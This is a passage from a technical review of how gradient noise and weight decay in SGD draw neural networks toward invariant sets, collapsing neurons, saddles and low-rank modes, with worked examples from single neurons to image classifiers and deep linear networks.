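The objection still applies to SGD itself. Larsson says that his methods do not immediately cover noise with covariance equal to the Hessian, a case he considers of particular interest. Better methods could not simply extend his conclusion to such noise, because the conclusion is false for the loss x₁⁴x₂⁴, where SGD stops on the axis but a process with isotropic noise does not. When some noise remains across the valley, as in the second loss of Corlouer and Macé, SGD does approach the most degenerate point, but for a different reason. A commenter in Erdil's thread suggested this reason, which is that uneven noise should push SGD away from places where the noise is strong. In the second loss the noise is weakest at the origin, so this effect happens to favor the same point as the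 Bayesian preference.

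## A single neuron whose weights shrink to zero

In the landscapes of the last section, gradient noise moved SGD among equally good solutions. It can also hold SGD at a point that is not a solution. The simplest case is a neuron whose weights shrink to zero even though the network would fit the data better with the neuron.

### Sets that SGD cannot leave

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set of SGD as a set of parameters that SGD never leaves once inside, for any learning rate, batch size or sequence of batches. The whole parameter space is trivially invariant, and so is any single point that fits every training example exactly, because no example produces a gradient there. The interesting invariant sets lie between these extremes and correspond to smaller networks.

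Suppose a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function satisfies σ(0) = 0, as tanh, ReLU and GELU do. The gradient for each outgoing weight contains the neuron's output as a factor, which is σ(0) = 0. The gradients for the incoming weights and bias contain the outgoing weights as factors, which are also zero. The gradients are therefore zero on every batch, and the neuron's weights and bias stay at zero. Zero outgoing weights alone are not enough, since label noise can push the two-weight network off the axis b = 0.

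Two neurons in the same layer also form an invariant set when their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights all match. Every batch then gives both neurons the same gradient, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets in which one neuron is zero and 9,900 in which two neurons are identical.

Both constructions come from reflection symmetries. Swapping two neurons in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights if the activation function is odd, like tanh. Each operation reflects parameter space across a mirror, the set of points it leaves in place. For the swap, these are the points where the two neurons are identical, and for the sign reversal, those where the neuron's weights are zero. The loss on any one example is the same at a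 point and its mirror image, so at the mirror its slope in the perpendicular direction is zero. Each example's gradient therefore points along the mirror, and SGD cannot step off it. ReLU and GELU are not odd, but Chen and colleagues prove that an approximate symmetry close to the mirror is enough.

Some invariant sets don't correspond to simpler networks. A softmax layer turns its inputs into probabilities, and adding the same constant to all the biases just before it doesn't change those probabilities. SGD without weight decay therefore keeps the sum of these biases at its initial value, so the parameters with that sum form an invariant set.

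### Why noise can pull towards zero

An invariant set matters for training only if runs get close to it and stay there. Chen and colleagues call an invariant set stochastically attractive if, for any chosen distance and any probability below one, a run that starts close enough to the set has at least that probability of staying within that distance of it forever.

Near an invariant set, the gradient noise across it shrinks in proportion to the distance. Geometric Brownian motion is the standard model of such noise in one dimension:

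dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW

where μ is the average growth rate, ζ is the strength of the noise and dW is a random increment. The average of θ grows as e^(μt), but a typical path can shrink even when μ is positive. Suppose each step multiplies θ by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average factor is 1, yet one step of each kind leaves only 0.75 of the starting value.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, a fluctuation x with mean zero lowers the logarithm on average by half its variance. In continuous time this gives

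d(log θ) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dW

for positive θ. If μ is less than ζ²/2, log θ drifts towards minus infinity and θ towards zero.

To apply this to SGD, Chen and colleagues approximate it by the equation

dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dW

where L is the loss and D is η/(2B) times the variance of the gradient on a single example, for batches of B examples. Each step of this process has the same mean and variance as a step of SGD. Suppose that θ = 0 is an invariant set. Then L′, D and D′ are all zero there, so close to zero L′(θ) ≈ L″(0)θ and 2D(θ) ≈ D″(0)θ². The equation becomes geometric Brownian motion with μ = −L″(0) and ζ² = D″(0). If D″(0) is positive, zero is therefore attractive when

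L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and not attractive when the sum is negative. In one dimension, then, noise can only strengthen the attraction. Even if L″(0) is negative, so that zero is a local maximum of the loss, enough noise keeps SGD there. Because D is proportional to η/B, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch lets SGD stay at a steeper maximum.

In several dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition, because the set may attract along some directions and repel along others. Noise can also repel in this case, since a sideways push increases the distance from the set. If the noise is independent and equally strong in k directions perpendicular to the set, the logarithm of the distance drifts at the rate μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2. Such noise attracts when k = 1, has no net effect when k = 2 and repels when k is 3 or more. Whether a real network collapses therefore depends on how the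 noise is spread across directions as well as on its strength.

### A maximum that traps SGD

The double well

L(θ) = ¼(θ² − μ)²

has minima at θ = ±√μ and a local maximum at zero, where the curvature is −μ. Chen and colleagues add noise of strength ζθ, so that zero is an invariant set. The condition above becomes −μ + ζ²/2 > 0. The maximum therefore traps the process once ζ exceeds √(2μ).

The long-run distribution of this process has an exact formula. Among positive values, its density is proportional to

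θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) e^(−θ²/ζ²)

The potential printed in the paper has an error that changes the exponent, but the stated threshold is correct. For weak noise, the density peaks at √(μ − ζ²), slightly inside the minimum. Once ζ² exceeds μ, the density is highest at zero, but runs that come close to zero still leave. When ζ² reaches 2μ, the area under the density curve near zero becomes infinite, so all the probability collects at zero itself.

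For μ = 1.5, the predicted threshold is ζ = 1.73. Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 paths at each of 50 noise levels, for up to 80,000 steps of length 0.0025, and counted those that ended within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero. The share rose abruptly near the threshold. Collapse is slow just above it. At ζ = 1.8, log θ falls by 0.12 per unit of time, so a typical path needs roughly 100,000 steps to get within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero.

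The loss is zero at both minima and μ²/4, or about 0.56, at the central maximum, where the runs collapse. Noise of constant strength would instead make that maximum the least likely place between the two minima.

### Signal against label noise

The same calculation applies to the smallest neural network, a single neuron with output w₂σ(w₁x). Chen and colleagues train it with noisy labels. Near the origin, the output is approximately σ′(0)w₁w₂x. If the loss is half the squared error, the sum w₁ + w₂ then has an average growth rate of σ′(0) times the mean of xy, and the difference w₁ − w₂ has the negative of that rate. If x and y are positively correlated, the sum grows and the neuron learns weights of the same sign. If the correlation is negative, the difference grows instead.

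Label noise multiplies the sum and the difference by random factors, so each follows geometric Brownian motion. Both collapse if

½ησ′(0)ζ² > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²

where σ′(0) is positive and ζ² is now the variance of the label noise. The right-hand side is the steepness of the best-fitting line through the origin, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the signal in the data. When the correct output is always zero, as in the two-weight network of the earlier sections, there is no signal and any amount of label noise makes the origin attractive.

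With ordinary learning rates, the theorem applies only to weak signals. If σ′(0) = 1, η = 0.01 and each batch has one example, the label noise would need a standard deviation above 14 for the theorem to apply to a line of slope 1. If the standard deviation is 1, only slopes below 0.005 disappear. For a linear neuron and inputs with mean square 1, losing such a slope raises the average squared error by at most 0.000025.

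Chen and colleagues checked the threshold by simulating the continuous equations on 32 data points. The inputs came from a standard normal distribution, and each label was the input plus an error with standard deviation 0.1, so the signal was close to 1. They ran 1,000 samples per noise level and counted a neuron as collapsed if its weights ended within 0.01 of the origin. The fraction of neurons that collapsed jumped near the predicted noise level.

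However, the runs began with weights of about 0.001, which already met the criterion for collapse. The experiment therefore tests stochastic attractivity, meaning whether noise keeps a neuron's small weights small, but not whether large weights would shrink.

In a separate experiment with two neurons and noisy labels, discrete gradient descent made the neurons' weights converge to the same values. Raising the learning rate sped up this collapse, but above a critical value the collapse no longer occurred. The one-dimensional condition for the continuous process has no such upper limit on the learning rate. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) likewise combines continuous theory with experiments on discrete SGD, and justifies this on the grounds that both processes have the same flat invariant sets.

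### Saddles with and without gradient noise

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work with the discrete steps of SGD directly.

Saddle points fall into two types, depending on whether the gradient noise vanishes there. At a Type-I saddle, the noise remains and pushes SGD off. At a Type-II saddle, every example's gradient is zero along the escape directions, so neither the gradient nor its noise pushes SGD off.

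A neuron with two inputs can be at either type of saddle. Suppose its output is u(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where the inputs are independent with mean zero, and the correct output is x₁. At u = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, the weighted sum includes only the irrelevant input, x₂. The gradient for u is −x₁x₂, which averages to zero but is nonzero on almost every example, so this is a Type-I saddle. If w₂ is also zero, the whole gradient is zero on every example and the saddle is Type-II. In a ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues found that training runs left a Type-I saddle at once but stayed near a Type-II saddle for a long time before escaping.

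They also prove that, for activation functions that pass through the origin and are approximately linear there, the point where all weights and biases are zero is a Type-II saddle unless it is a local minimum. Networks that start with small weights therefore start near such a saddle.

Close to a Type-II saddle, and along a single direction, each step of SGD multiplies the distance θ from the saddle by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. After many steps the logarithm of the distance is a sum of independent terms log|1 − ηh|. By the law of large numbers, the distance converges to zero in probability exactly when

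E log|1 − ηh| < 0

where E is the average over batches. This average is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which the logarithm of the distance changes. For small η it is approximately −ηE[h] − ½η²E[h²]. The second term is the discrete counterpart of the −ζ²/2 in geometric Brownian motion.

Suppose h is 2 or −2.2 with equal chance. The average curvature is −0.1, so gradient descent on the full data moves away from the saddle. For SGD, one step of each kind multiplies the distance by

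(1 − 2η)(1 + 2.2η) = 1 + 0.2η − 4.4η²

which is below 1 once η exceeds 0.2/4.4, just above 0.045. SGD collapses to the saddle at any learning rate between that value and about 0.70, where the product reaches −1 and the distance starts to grow again.

If a network outputs uw on a constant input of 1 and its label is 2 or −2.2, the difference w − u has curvature 2 or −2.2 and shrinks at learning rates between about 0.045 and 0.70. The sum w + u has curvature −2 or 2.2 and shrinks at every learning rate below about 0.65. Both weights therefore go to zero at learning rates between 0.045 and 0.65. Between 0.65 and 0.70, the difference shrinks but the sum grows, so the output becomes positive although the average label is −0.1. Ziyin and colleagues call this phase incorrect learning.

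The labels can also be read as a signal of −0.1 plus noise of ±2.1. Under the continuous condition of Chen and colleagues, collapse then requires η to exceed 0.2/4.41, again just above 0.045. Both theories put the start of collapse at about this value of η, but only the discrete theory also gives the value at which collapse ends.

The collapse also disappears when the learning rate is small enough. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) notes that in these analyses the average curvature again determines the outcome as the steps shrink. The paper's own bound shows that SGD can still differ from gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, if pretraining gets longer as the steps get smaller.

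### Typical runs and average distances

A sequence converges to zero in probability if, for any positive distance, the chance of being farther than that from zero goes to zero. A stricter requirement is that a moment, meaning an average such as the mean distance or the mean squared distance, go to zero. Judging convergence by moments leads to the wrong conclusion at saddles.

In the example above with η = 0.1, two typical steps multiply the distance by 0.8 × 1.22 = 0.976. After 1,000 steps, the median run is at about five millionths of its starting distance. But the mean of θ grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, as it would under gradient descent, and is about 21,000 times its starting value by then. Fewer than 4% of runs are farther away than they started, and a few very distant ones account for the growth in the mean. (In a real network, the higher-order terms of the loss eventually limit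 how far these runs go.)

Ziyin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. The mean position always follows gradient descent on the average curvature. A strict saddle has negative curvature in some direction, so the mean moves away from the saddle for almost every starting point. No moment of order one or higher of the distance to the saddle can then go to zero. A test based on these moments would therefore classify every strict saddle as unstable, including those where almost every run ends.

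Ziyin and colleagues trained a single neuron with the swish activation on 100 examples whose labels were mostly noise. The loss had a sharp minimum that generalised well, a flatter minimum that generalised worse, and a saddle at the origin whose test performance lay between the two. A theory based on the mean squared distance predicts that raising the learning rate moves SGD from the sharp minimum to the flatter one. In the experiment, raising it moved SGD from either minimum to the saddle, and raising it further made SGD diverge. The training loss is higher at the saddle than at either minimum, so neither a tendency towards lower loss nor a tendency towards flat minima explains the result.

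### Weight decay and mirror symmetries

Weight decay can produce the same collapse without any noise. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves a theorem for any loss with a mirror symmetry, to which weight decay adds γ times the squared length of the parameter vector. It has four parts:

- On the mirror, the gradient has no component across it, so the mirror is an invariant set.
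- The Hessian there splits into two separate blocks, one for directions along the mirror and one for directions across it.
- For any point off the mirror, sufficiently strong weight decay makes the total loss lower at the nearest point on the mirror.
- If the curvature of the loss is bounded below, there is a finite strength of weight decay above which every minimum lies on the mirror.

Moving to the mirror always shortens the parameter vector, which lowers the penalty. Near the mirror, the original loss changes only with the square of the distance s, because it has the same value at mirror-image points. The penalty also grows as s², so a finite γ is enough to outweigh any decrease in the original loss from leaving the mirror.

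In ordinary linear regression with one weight and the loss (w − 1)² + γw², the minimum is at w = 1/(1 + γ), which is never zero. Replacing w by a product ab gives the loss (ab − 1)² + γ(a² + b²). For γ below 1, the minima have ab = 1 − γ, and for γ of 1 or more the only minimum is a = b = 0. The product therefore reaches exactly zero at a finite penalty, as a weight can in the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute values of weights to remove unneeded inputs.

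According to Ziyin, rescaling symmetries lead to zero weights, rotation symmetries to low-rank matrices, and permutation symmetries to identical neurons.

Ziyin analyzes gradient noise using the Lyapunov exponent, with the weight decay added to each curvature. He derives the critical learning rate by treating the Hessian as diagonal and describes the result as only qualitatively correct, so the case for noise is less rigorous than the case for weight decay. His experiments support it, however. When he trained linear regression with SGD, the solutions were not sparse at any learning rate, but once he added a redundant rescaling symmetry, they became sparse at large learning rates, even without weight decay.

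Weight decay and noise reinforce each other in causing collapse. In the example with curvatures 2 and −2.2, weight decay that adds more than 0.1 to the curvature turns the saddle into a minimum. If it adds only 0.05, it halves the learning rate at which noise causes collapse, to about 0.023. A collapsed neuron in a network trained with both is therefore weak evidence that either one alone caused the collapse. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) treats both as ways for a network to lose capacity, and proposes a method that removes the discrete symmetries.

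### Collapse, training loss and λ

Attraction to an invariant set can raise the training loss, as it does in the double well and the swish neuron. Ziyin and colleagues found the same in a regression with 200 inputs, written so that its minima match the lasso solution. Half the weights in that solution are zero. SGD found it at a small learning rate, but at a large one it set more than half the weights to zero. Losing a neuron can improve predictions on new data if the neuron had learned noise in the training set, but can worsen them if it had learned a real pattern. Chen and colleagues use a teacher–student model of linear networks to argue that losing neurons often helps, and they report collapse in the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

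Invariance concerns the gradients of individual examples, while λ concerns volume, so a set can be invariant without having low λ, and vice versa. For a one-weight model with output wx and correct output x, the point w = 1 is an invariant set but has no degeneracy. The line of minima in the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² from the last section is degenerate but not invariant, because label noise pushes SGD off it.

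The comparison cannot be made at a saddle, such as the origin of the network with labels 2 and −2.2, because λ is defined above only for minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) accordingly lists attraction to invariant sets separately from the slowing of SGD along degenerate directions.

The two preferences agree when the correct output of the two-weight network is zero, because label noise draws SGD to the origin, which is also the most degenerate solution. But more data affects them differently. With labels of 2 and −2.2 and η = 0.1, SGD collapses to an output of zero however many examples there are, because the threshold for collapse depends on the learning rate and the noise in each batch. A Bayesian learner that treats the labels as −0.1 plus Gaussian noise instead accumulates evidence. After 10,000 examples, the data are about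 80,000 times more probable under an output of −0.1 than under an output of zero, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples.

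## Image classifiers that lose neurons during training

The last section's calculations show that gradient noise can hold a single neuron at zero if the signal in the data is weak enough. Nobody can check that condition by hand in a network with thousands of neurons, so Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers and counted how many distinct neurons were left. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images in 100 classes. Both networks were small and several years old even in 2023. In these networks, a neuron is a channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

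They replaced the ReLU activation with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons would have complicated the count. Every run used SGD with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The weight decay makes the results harder to interpret, since it can cause collapse without any noise.

### Counting distinct neurons

For two neurons in the same layer with weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, the normalised distance is

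2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²)

This distance is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for perpendicular ones. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, so the distances in a layer without duplicates cluster around 2. In some layers they stayed there throughout training. In others, a peak near 0 formed during training, which means that neurons that had started with unrelated weights became near copies of each other. The single-neuron simulation started close to zero, so it could not show this kind of approach from far away.

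Chen and colleagues then clustered a layer's neurons by their incoming weights alone and looked at the outgoing weights in the same order. They used a VGG-16 trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a ResNet-18 trained for a million steps at 0.02. They chose six layers to illustrate both outcomes. Four had large clusters that also appeared in the outgoing weights, and two had little collapse.

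The match is important because an invariant set requires the outgoing weights to agree as well as the incoming ones, but weight decay would produce it even without gradient noise. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, every batch gives their outgoing weights the same gradient, so only weight decay changes the difference between their outgoing weights. With the VGG-16 settings, weight decay shrinks that difference by about 0.05% per step, or by a factor of about 150 every 10,000 steps. The clusters therefore show that neurons got close to an invariant set, but not that gradient noise brought them there.

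To count the independent neurons in each layer, Chen and colleagues first removed "vanishing" neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the layer's largest norm. They then counted each group of "identical" neurons as one. They give the threshold for "identical" in two forms, a difference below 10% of the norms and a normalised distance below 0.1. These are not equivalent, because the normalised distance uses squares. For vectors of equal length, the first allows an angle of about 6° and the second about 18°. Angles this small are unlikely to occur by chance in so many dimensions, so the clusters are real under either threshold, but the exact counts depend on which one the code used.

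### Learning rate, label noise and batch size

After 100,000 steps, networks trained at larger learning rates usually had fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of neurons that were independent fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that collapse removes excess capacity. In ResNet-18, the fraction rose and fell from layer to layer. This network has residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so a neuron has to vanish in both layers to be in an invariant set. Chen and colleagues believe this stricter condition explains the variation between layers.

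A larger learning rate increases the effect of gradient noise, but it also strengthens weight decay and moves the network further in the same number of steps. A neuron that gets no gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 4,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and in about 46,000 steps at 0.01. If its gradients stopped two thirds of the way through a run of 100,000 steps, the neuron could count as vanished at the larger rate and alive at the smaller one, even if the noise were the same.

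The experiment with label noise avoids this problem. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.02 for ResNet-18, and training lasted a million steps. In each new batch, a fixed share of the examples got a random wrong label. More label noise led to fewer independent neurons.

This is better evidence that noise has an effect, but it is not conclusive. With the usual cross-entropy loss, random wrong labels have the same average effect as softened labels, which give every wrong class a small probability. Random wrong labels therefore both add noise and weaken the signal that keeps neurons alive. Training directly on the softened labels would separate the two effects, because it removes the label noise without changing the average loss.

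With the learning rate fixed at 0.02, changing the batch size shifted the counts in complicated ways that don't fit the theory well. In theory, halving the batch should act like doubling the learning rate. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the mismatch comes from sampling without replacement, together with the random transformations they applied to the images. Weight decay may also explain it. Its strength at each step doesn't depend on batch size, so if it caused part of the learning-rate effect, smaller batches would not reproduce that part. Runs without weight decay would help to settle this, but Chen and colleagues report none.

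### Dropping the learning rate later

Developers often train at a high learning rate and then reduce it. Staying longer at the high rate can improve the final accuracy even after the loss and accuracy have stopped changing, and the reason is not obvious.

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons keep collapsing during this apparent standstill. A longer phase at the high rate brings them closer to an invariant set. After the drop, the set may no longer attract them, but neurons that are closer to it need more time to get away. The network then fits the data with fewer distinct neurons and learns less of the noise in it. (The next section derives this behaviour in linear networks.)

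To test the idea, they trained both classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. They saved the networks after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps, and continued training from each of these points at 0.01. Final test accuracy, averaged over eight runs, was higher the later they lowered the learning rate. The networks that had trained longer at the high rate also had fewer independent neurons when the rate was lowered.

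The neurons did keep collapsing while the loss curve was flat, as predicted. It is less clear whether the collapse improved the accuracy. The two changed together across three drop times, but four times as much training at a high learning rate also changes much else in a network, including the size of its weights and the features it has learned. The explanation also requires the copies to stay together after the drop, and the counts were taken before it.

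A more convincing test would separate the copies after 40,000 steps and then drop the learning rate. Raising the outgoing weights of one copy and lowering those of the other by the same amount would separate them without changing the output. If the gain in accuracy disappeared, collapse would be a likely cause. The existing experiment alone makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

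### ResNets that stay at low rank

Ziyin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different settings, using SGD without momentum, a batch size of 32 and 100,000 steps. They mention no weight decay for these runs. Their version of the network has 11 million parameters and reaches 94% test accuracy under standard training. They computed the rank of the network's internal representation (the number of independent directions in which it varies between images) rather than counting neurons.

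They trained many copies with different learning rates and amounts of label noise. The rank changed abruptly at a boundary between these settings, whether the wrong labels were redrawn at every step or fixed from the start. The share of convolutional weights close to zero followed a similar pattern. When the label noise was strong, test accuracy was highest near the boundary. Networks trained with strong noise and a small learning rate had full rank but did no better than guessing.

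Larger batches allowed the network to leave the low-rank state. The theory predicts this effect, but Chen and colleagues did not find it consistently. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things under different settings.

They may also concern different stages of training. A network that ends training with low rank may never have left the Type-II saddle near its small initial weights. Ziyin and colleagues describe such saddles as a major obstacle early in training. The VGG-16 neurons that became near copies, however, started far apart.

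### A theorem for very wide ReLU networks

In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) prove what they call effective width collapse. In a network with infinitely many neurons, the incoming weights end up pointing in only finitely many directions, so a finite network can compute the same function.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output, trained with squared error and weight decay. The output is the average over all neurons, and SGD adds isotropic Gaussian noise to every step. As the number of neurons grows and the steps shrink, the network can be described by the distribution of its neurons' weights, and the others affect each neuron only through their combined output. An earlier theorem guarantees that this distribution settles into a unique final state if the activation is bounded and smooth.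 Liang and colleagues approximate ReLU with such activations and study how the final state changes as the added noise goes to zero.

A short calculation shows why few directions survive. Take a neuron with output weight a, and let the vector z contain its incoming weights and bias. As long as the neuron is active on the same training examples, its cost is

a(c·z) + (γ/2)(a² + ‖z‖²)

where γ is the strength of weight decay and the vector c depends on the network's remaining errors on those examples. With the best choice of a, the cost becomes

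(γ/2)(‖z‖² − (c·z)²/γ²)

If this is positive, weight decay adds more to the loss than the neuron removes by reducing the error, and the neuron shrinks to zero. If it is negative, the neuron grows, which reduces the errors and therefore c, until further growth no longer lowers the loss. In the limit, neurons can keep nonzero weights only in directions where these two effects balance exactly. Liang and colleagues prove that there are at most 2P − 1 such directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups (one of which may be empty). They also prove that no two surviving directions produce the same pattern of positive, zero and negative values on the training inputs.

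The bound is useful only for small problems. Ten training points on a line give P = 10 and at most 19 directions. For two points at x and −x with equal labels, the bound is 3, and a separate result shows that the learned function has no kinks if x is shorter than 1 and at most two otherwise. But for 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, as in CIFAR-10, the bound for typical data has about 5,000 digits, so no real network is wide enough to be limited by it. The collapse can be much stronger than the bound requires. In a simulation with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, Liang and colleagues found that the neurons lined up along a small number of directions.

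The theorem assumes little about the data beyond distinct inputs, whereas earlier proofs for regression required special datasets, such as perpendicular inputs. However, it requires infinite width and infinite training time. The weight decay can have any strength as long as it stays positive. The theorem's claim about directions also assumes that the distribution of neurons converges to a limit, in a strong enough sense, as the noise disappears. Liang and colleagues consider this convergence hard to prove in general.

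Despite its title, the theorem is of little use for understanding the noise of ordinary SGD. When the steps become infinitely small, the noise from random batches averages out, leaving only the added isotropic noise. The noise that drives stochastic collapse is therefore absent, and weight decay causes the collapse instead. The theorem also assumes that training time goes to infinity before the added noise goes to zero, so a run without added noise could stop at a solution that the theorem does not describe.

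### Adam and large models

Most large language models are trained with variants of Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The invariant sets remain invariant under Adam, because a neuron whose gradients have always been zero keeps the same weights, and two identical neurons with the same gradient history receive the same steps.

The argument for attraction is harder to apply to Adam. It relies on random steps that shrink in proportion to the distance from the invariant set, and Adam largely cancels this shrinking by dividing by a running average of gradient size. If a neuron approaches the set slowly, the running average falls along with its gradients, so the steps stay about the same size until the gradients are small compared with the constant added to Adam's denominator.

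Ziyin and colleagues nevertheless found low-rank solutions under Adam, at learning rates and noise levels similar to those for SGD. They used two-layer networks with linear, tanh, ReLU and swish activations, trained on a mixture of signal and noise. They suggest that the effect occurs with all methods that use gradients from small batches. Results from four kinds of small network are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the analysis for SGD does not explain why Adam behaves the same way.

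An 11-million-parameter ResNet is also far smaller than language models with many billions of parameters. Chen and colleagues left transformers, the architecture of these language models, out of their analysis for simplicity, though they expect much of the theory to apply. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that Type-II saddles could explain why transformers need warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises slowly from a small value. Without it, they write, a transformer often gets stuck in a low-capacity state. They did not test this explanation on a transformer, and too high a learning rate at the start can also ruin training in other ways.

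## Deep linear networks and the rank of what they learn

The image classifiers in the last section kept losing neurons while their loss curves were flat. In a deep linear network, we can calculate which parts should disappear in this way and how long they take to come back. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It computes Wx, where W is the product of the weight matrices, so it can represent only linear functions. Its loss is still a complicated function of the weights, as it was for the two-weight network with output abx.

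### Learning one mode at a time

Suppose the correct output for an input x is Mx, where M is a fixed matrix called the teacher. The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s, called its singular value. An input of length 1 along the input direction produces an output of length s along the output direction. The rank of the matrix is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

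Each mode evolves on its own under three assumptions. The inputs are whitened, meaning that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The weights are aligned, so the network's modes have the same directions as the teacher's. They are also balanced, so every layer contributes equally to each mode. In a two-layer network, each mode then behaves like the two-weight network with a = b. Let q = ab be the strength learned so far, and let the loss be (s − q)²/2. With very small steps, a changes at the rate b(s − q) and b at the rate a(s − q), so

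dq/dt = 2q(s − q)

where each step of SGD advances the time t by η. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, a 2026 paper by Corlouer, Semler, Strang and Gietelink Oldenziel, starts from the solution that Saxe and colleagues found in 2013:

q(t) = s / (1 + (s/q₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

This is a logistic curve. The mode grows exponentially from its initial strength q₀ and levels off at s. From q₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.1 reach half their final strength at t = 3.5, 6.2 and 23. With η = 0.1, this takes about 35, 62 and 230 steps.

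Before each new mode grows, the network's gradient is almost zero and its loss hardly changes. The network is then close to a saddle point at which it has learned the strongest modes and none of the others. Its rank rises by one each time it leaves a saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It requires small initial weights, because with large ones all the modes change together.

These saddles are highly degenerate. Multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix P and the next by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so each saddle belongs to a continuous family of critical points. Many other directions are flat too. For two layers of 12 × 12 weights and a teacher with three modes, the Hessian at the origin has 72 nonzero eigenvalues, half of them negative, and the other 216 directions have no curvature.

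With more than two layers, the network needs longer to leave the origin, as in the earlier example of a chain of three weights. For k layers, the equation becomes

dq/dt = k(s − q) q^(2 − 2/k)

Dividing q₀ by ten adds only 1.15/s to the waiting time in a two-layer network but multiplies it by about 3.2 in a four-layer network. Gradient descent therefore slows down near these saddles but eventually gets past them.

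### When label noise keeps a mode at zero

Chen and colleagues add noise to the two-layer case. Their student network trains on a fixed dataset whose labels contain errors, so s now means the strength of a mode in the training data, including the part that comes from those errors. At every step they also add fresh label noise of variance ζ². They assume that this noise has constant strength and acts separately on each mode of the data. The equation for one mode becomes

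dq = 2q(s + ηζ²/2 − q) dt + 2√(ηζ²) q dW

where dW is a random increment. In terms of the weight √q that each layer contributes, this is the double well from the section on single neurons, so zero is again an invariant set. Taking logarithms shows what happens near it. When q is small, log q drifts at the rate 2s − ηζ². A mode with s below ηζ²/2 therefore shrinks towards zero, even though learning it would lower the training loss.

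With η = 0.1 and ζ² = 4, the threshold is 0.2. The table shows what the theory predicts for three modes, and what changes if the learning rate later drops to 0.01.

| Strength s in the data | Drift of log q near zero, η = 0.1 | Long-run average of q | Most probable q | Drift of log q near zero, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

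At the higher learning rate, the network never learns the weakest mode. The middle mode survives but spends much of its time near zero, because it falls below a second threshold, 3ηζ²/2 (here 0.6), under which the most probable strength is zero. Even the strongest mode ends up weaker than it is in the data.

After the drop, the threshold is 0.02 and all three modes can grow, but the weakest starts from wherever the first phase left it. In 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, the median of log q falls by 20, which shrinks the mode to about two billionths of its initial strength. Recovering from this takes about 12,500 steps at η = 0.01, and more if the first phase is longer. If training stops before the weakest mode recovers, the network has learned the two stronger modes at nearly full strength but not the weakest.

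Chen and colleagues argue that this helps on new data because label errors create spurious modes, most of them weak. In a large square matrix, for example, the errors can be scaled so that they alone produce singular values between 0 and 2. A teacher mode of strength 2 then appears in the data at 2.5, while teacher modes weaker than 1 cannot be distinguished from the errors. A collapse threshold between 2 and 2.5 would remove the spurious modes and keep the teacher mode of strength 2. That mode would have an average strength of 0.5 or less until the learning rate dropped, so both phases are necessary. However, the threshold depends only on the learning rate and the added noise, so it may not fall in that range. A threshold above 2.5 would remove the teacher mode as well.

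The experiments tested the theory on a teacher of rank 8 with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 1,024 examples. The student trained for 50,000 steps at η = 3.0 after a warm-up, then for 10,000 steps at η = 0.3. These runs satisfied all the theory's assumptions by design, and the student performed better on new data when the labels had more noise. In another experiment without added label noise, smaller batches also improved performance. Ordinary batch noise can play the same role as label noise here because, with 1,024 examples and 64 inputs, a linear network generally cannot fit noisy labels exactly, so errors remain at the minimum and keep the gradients noisy.

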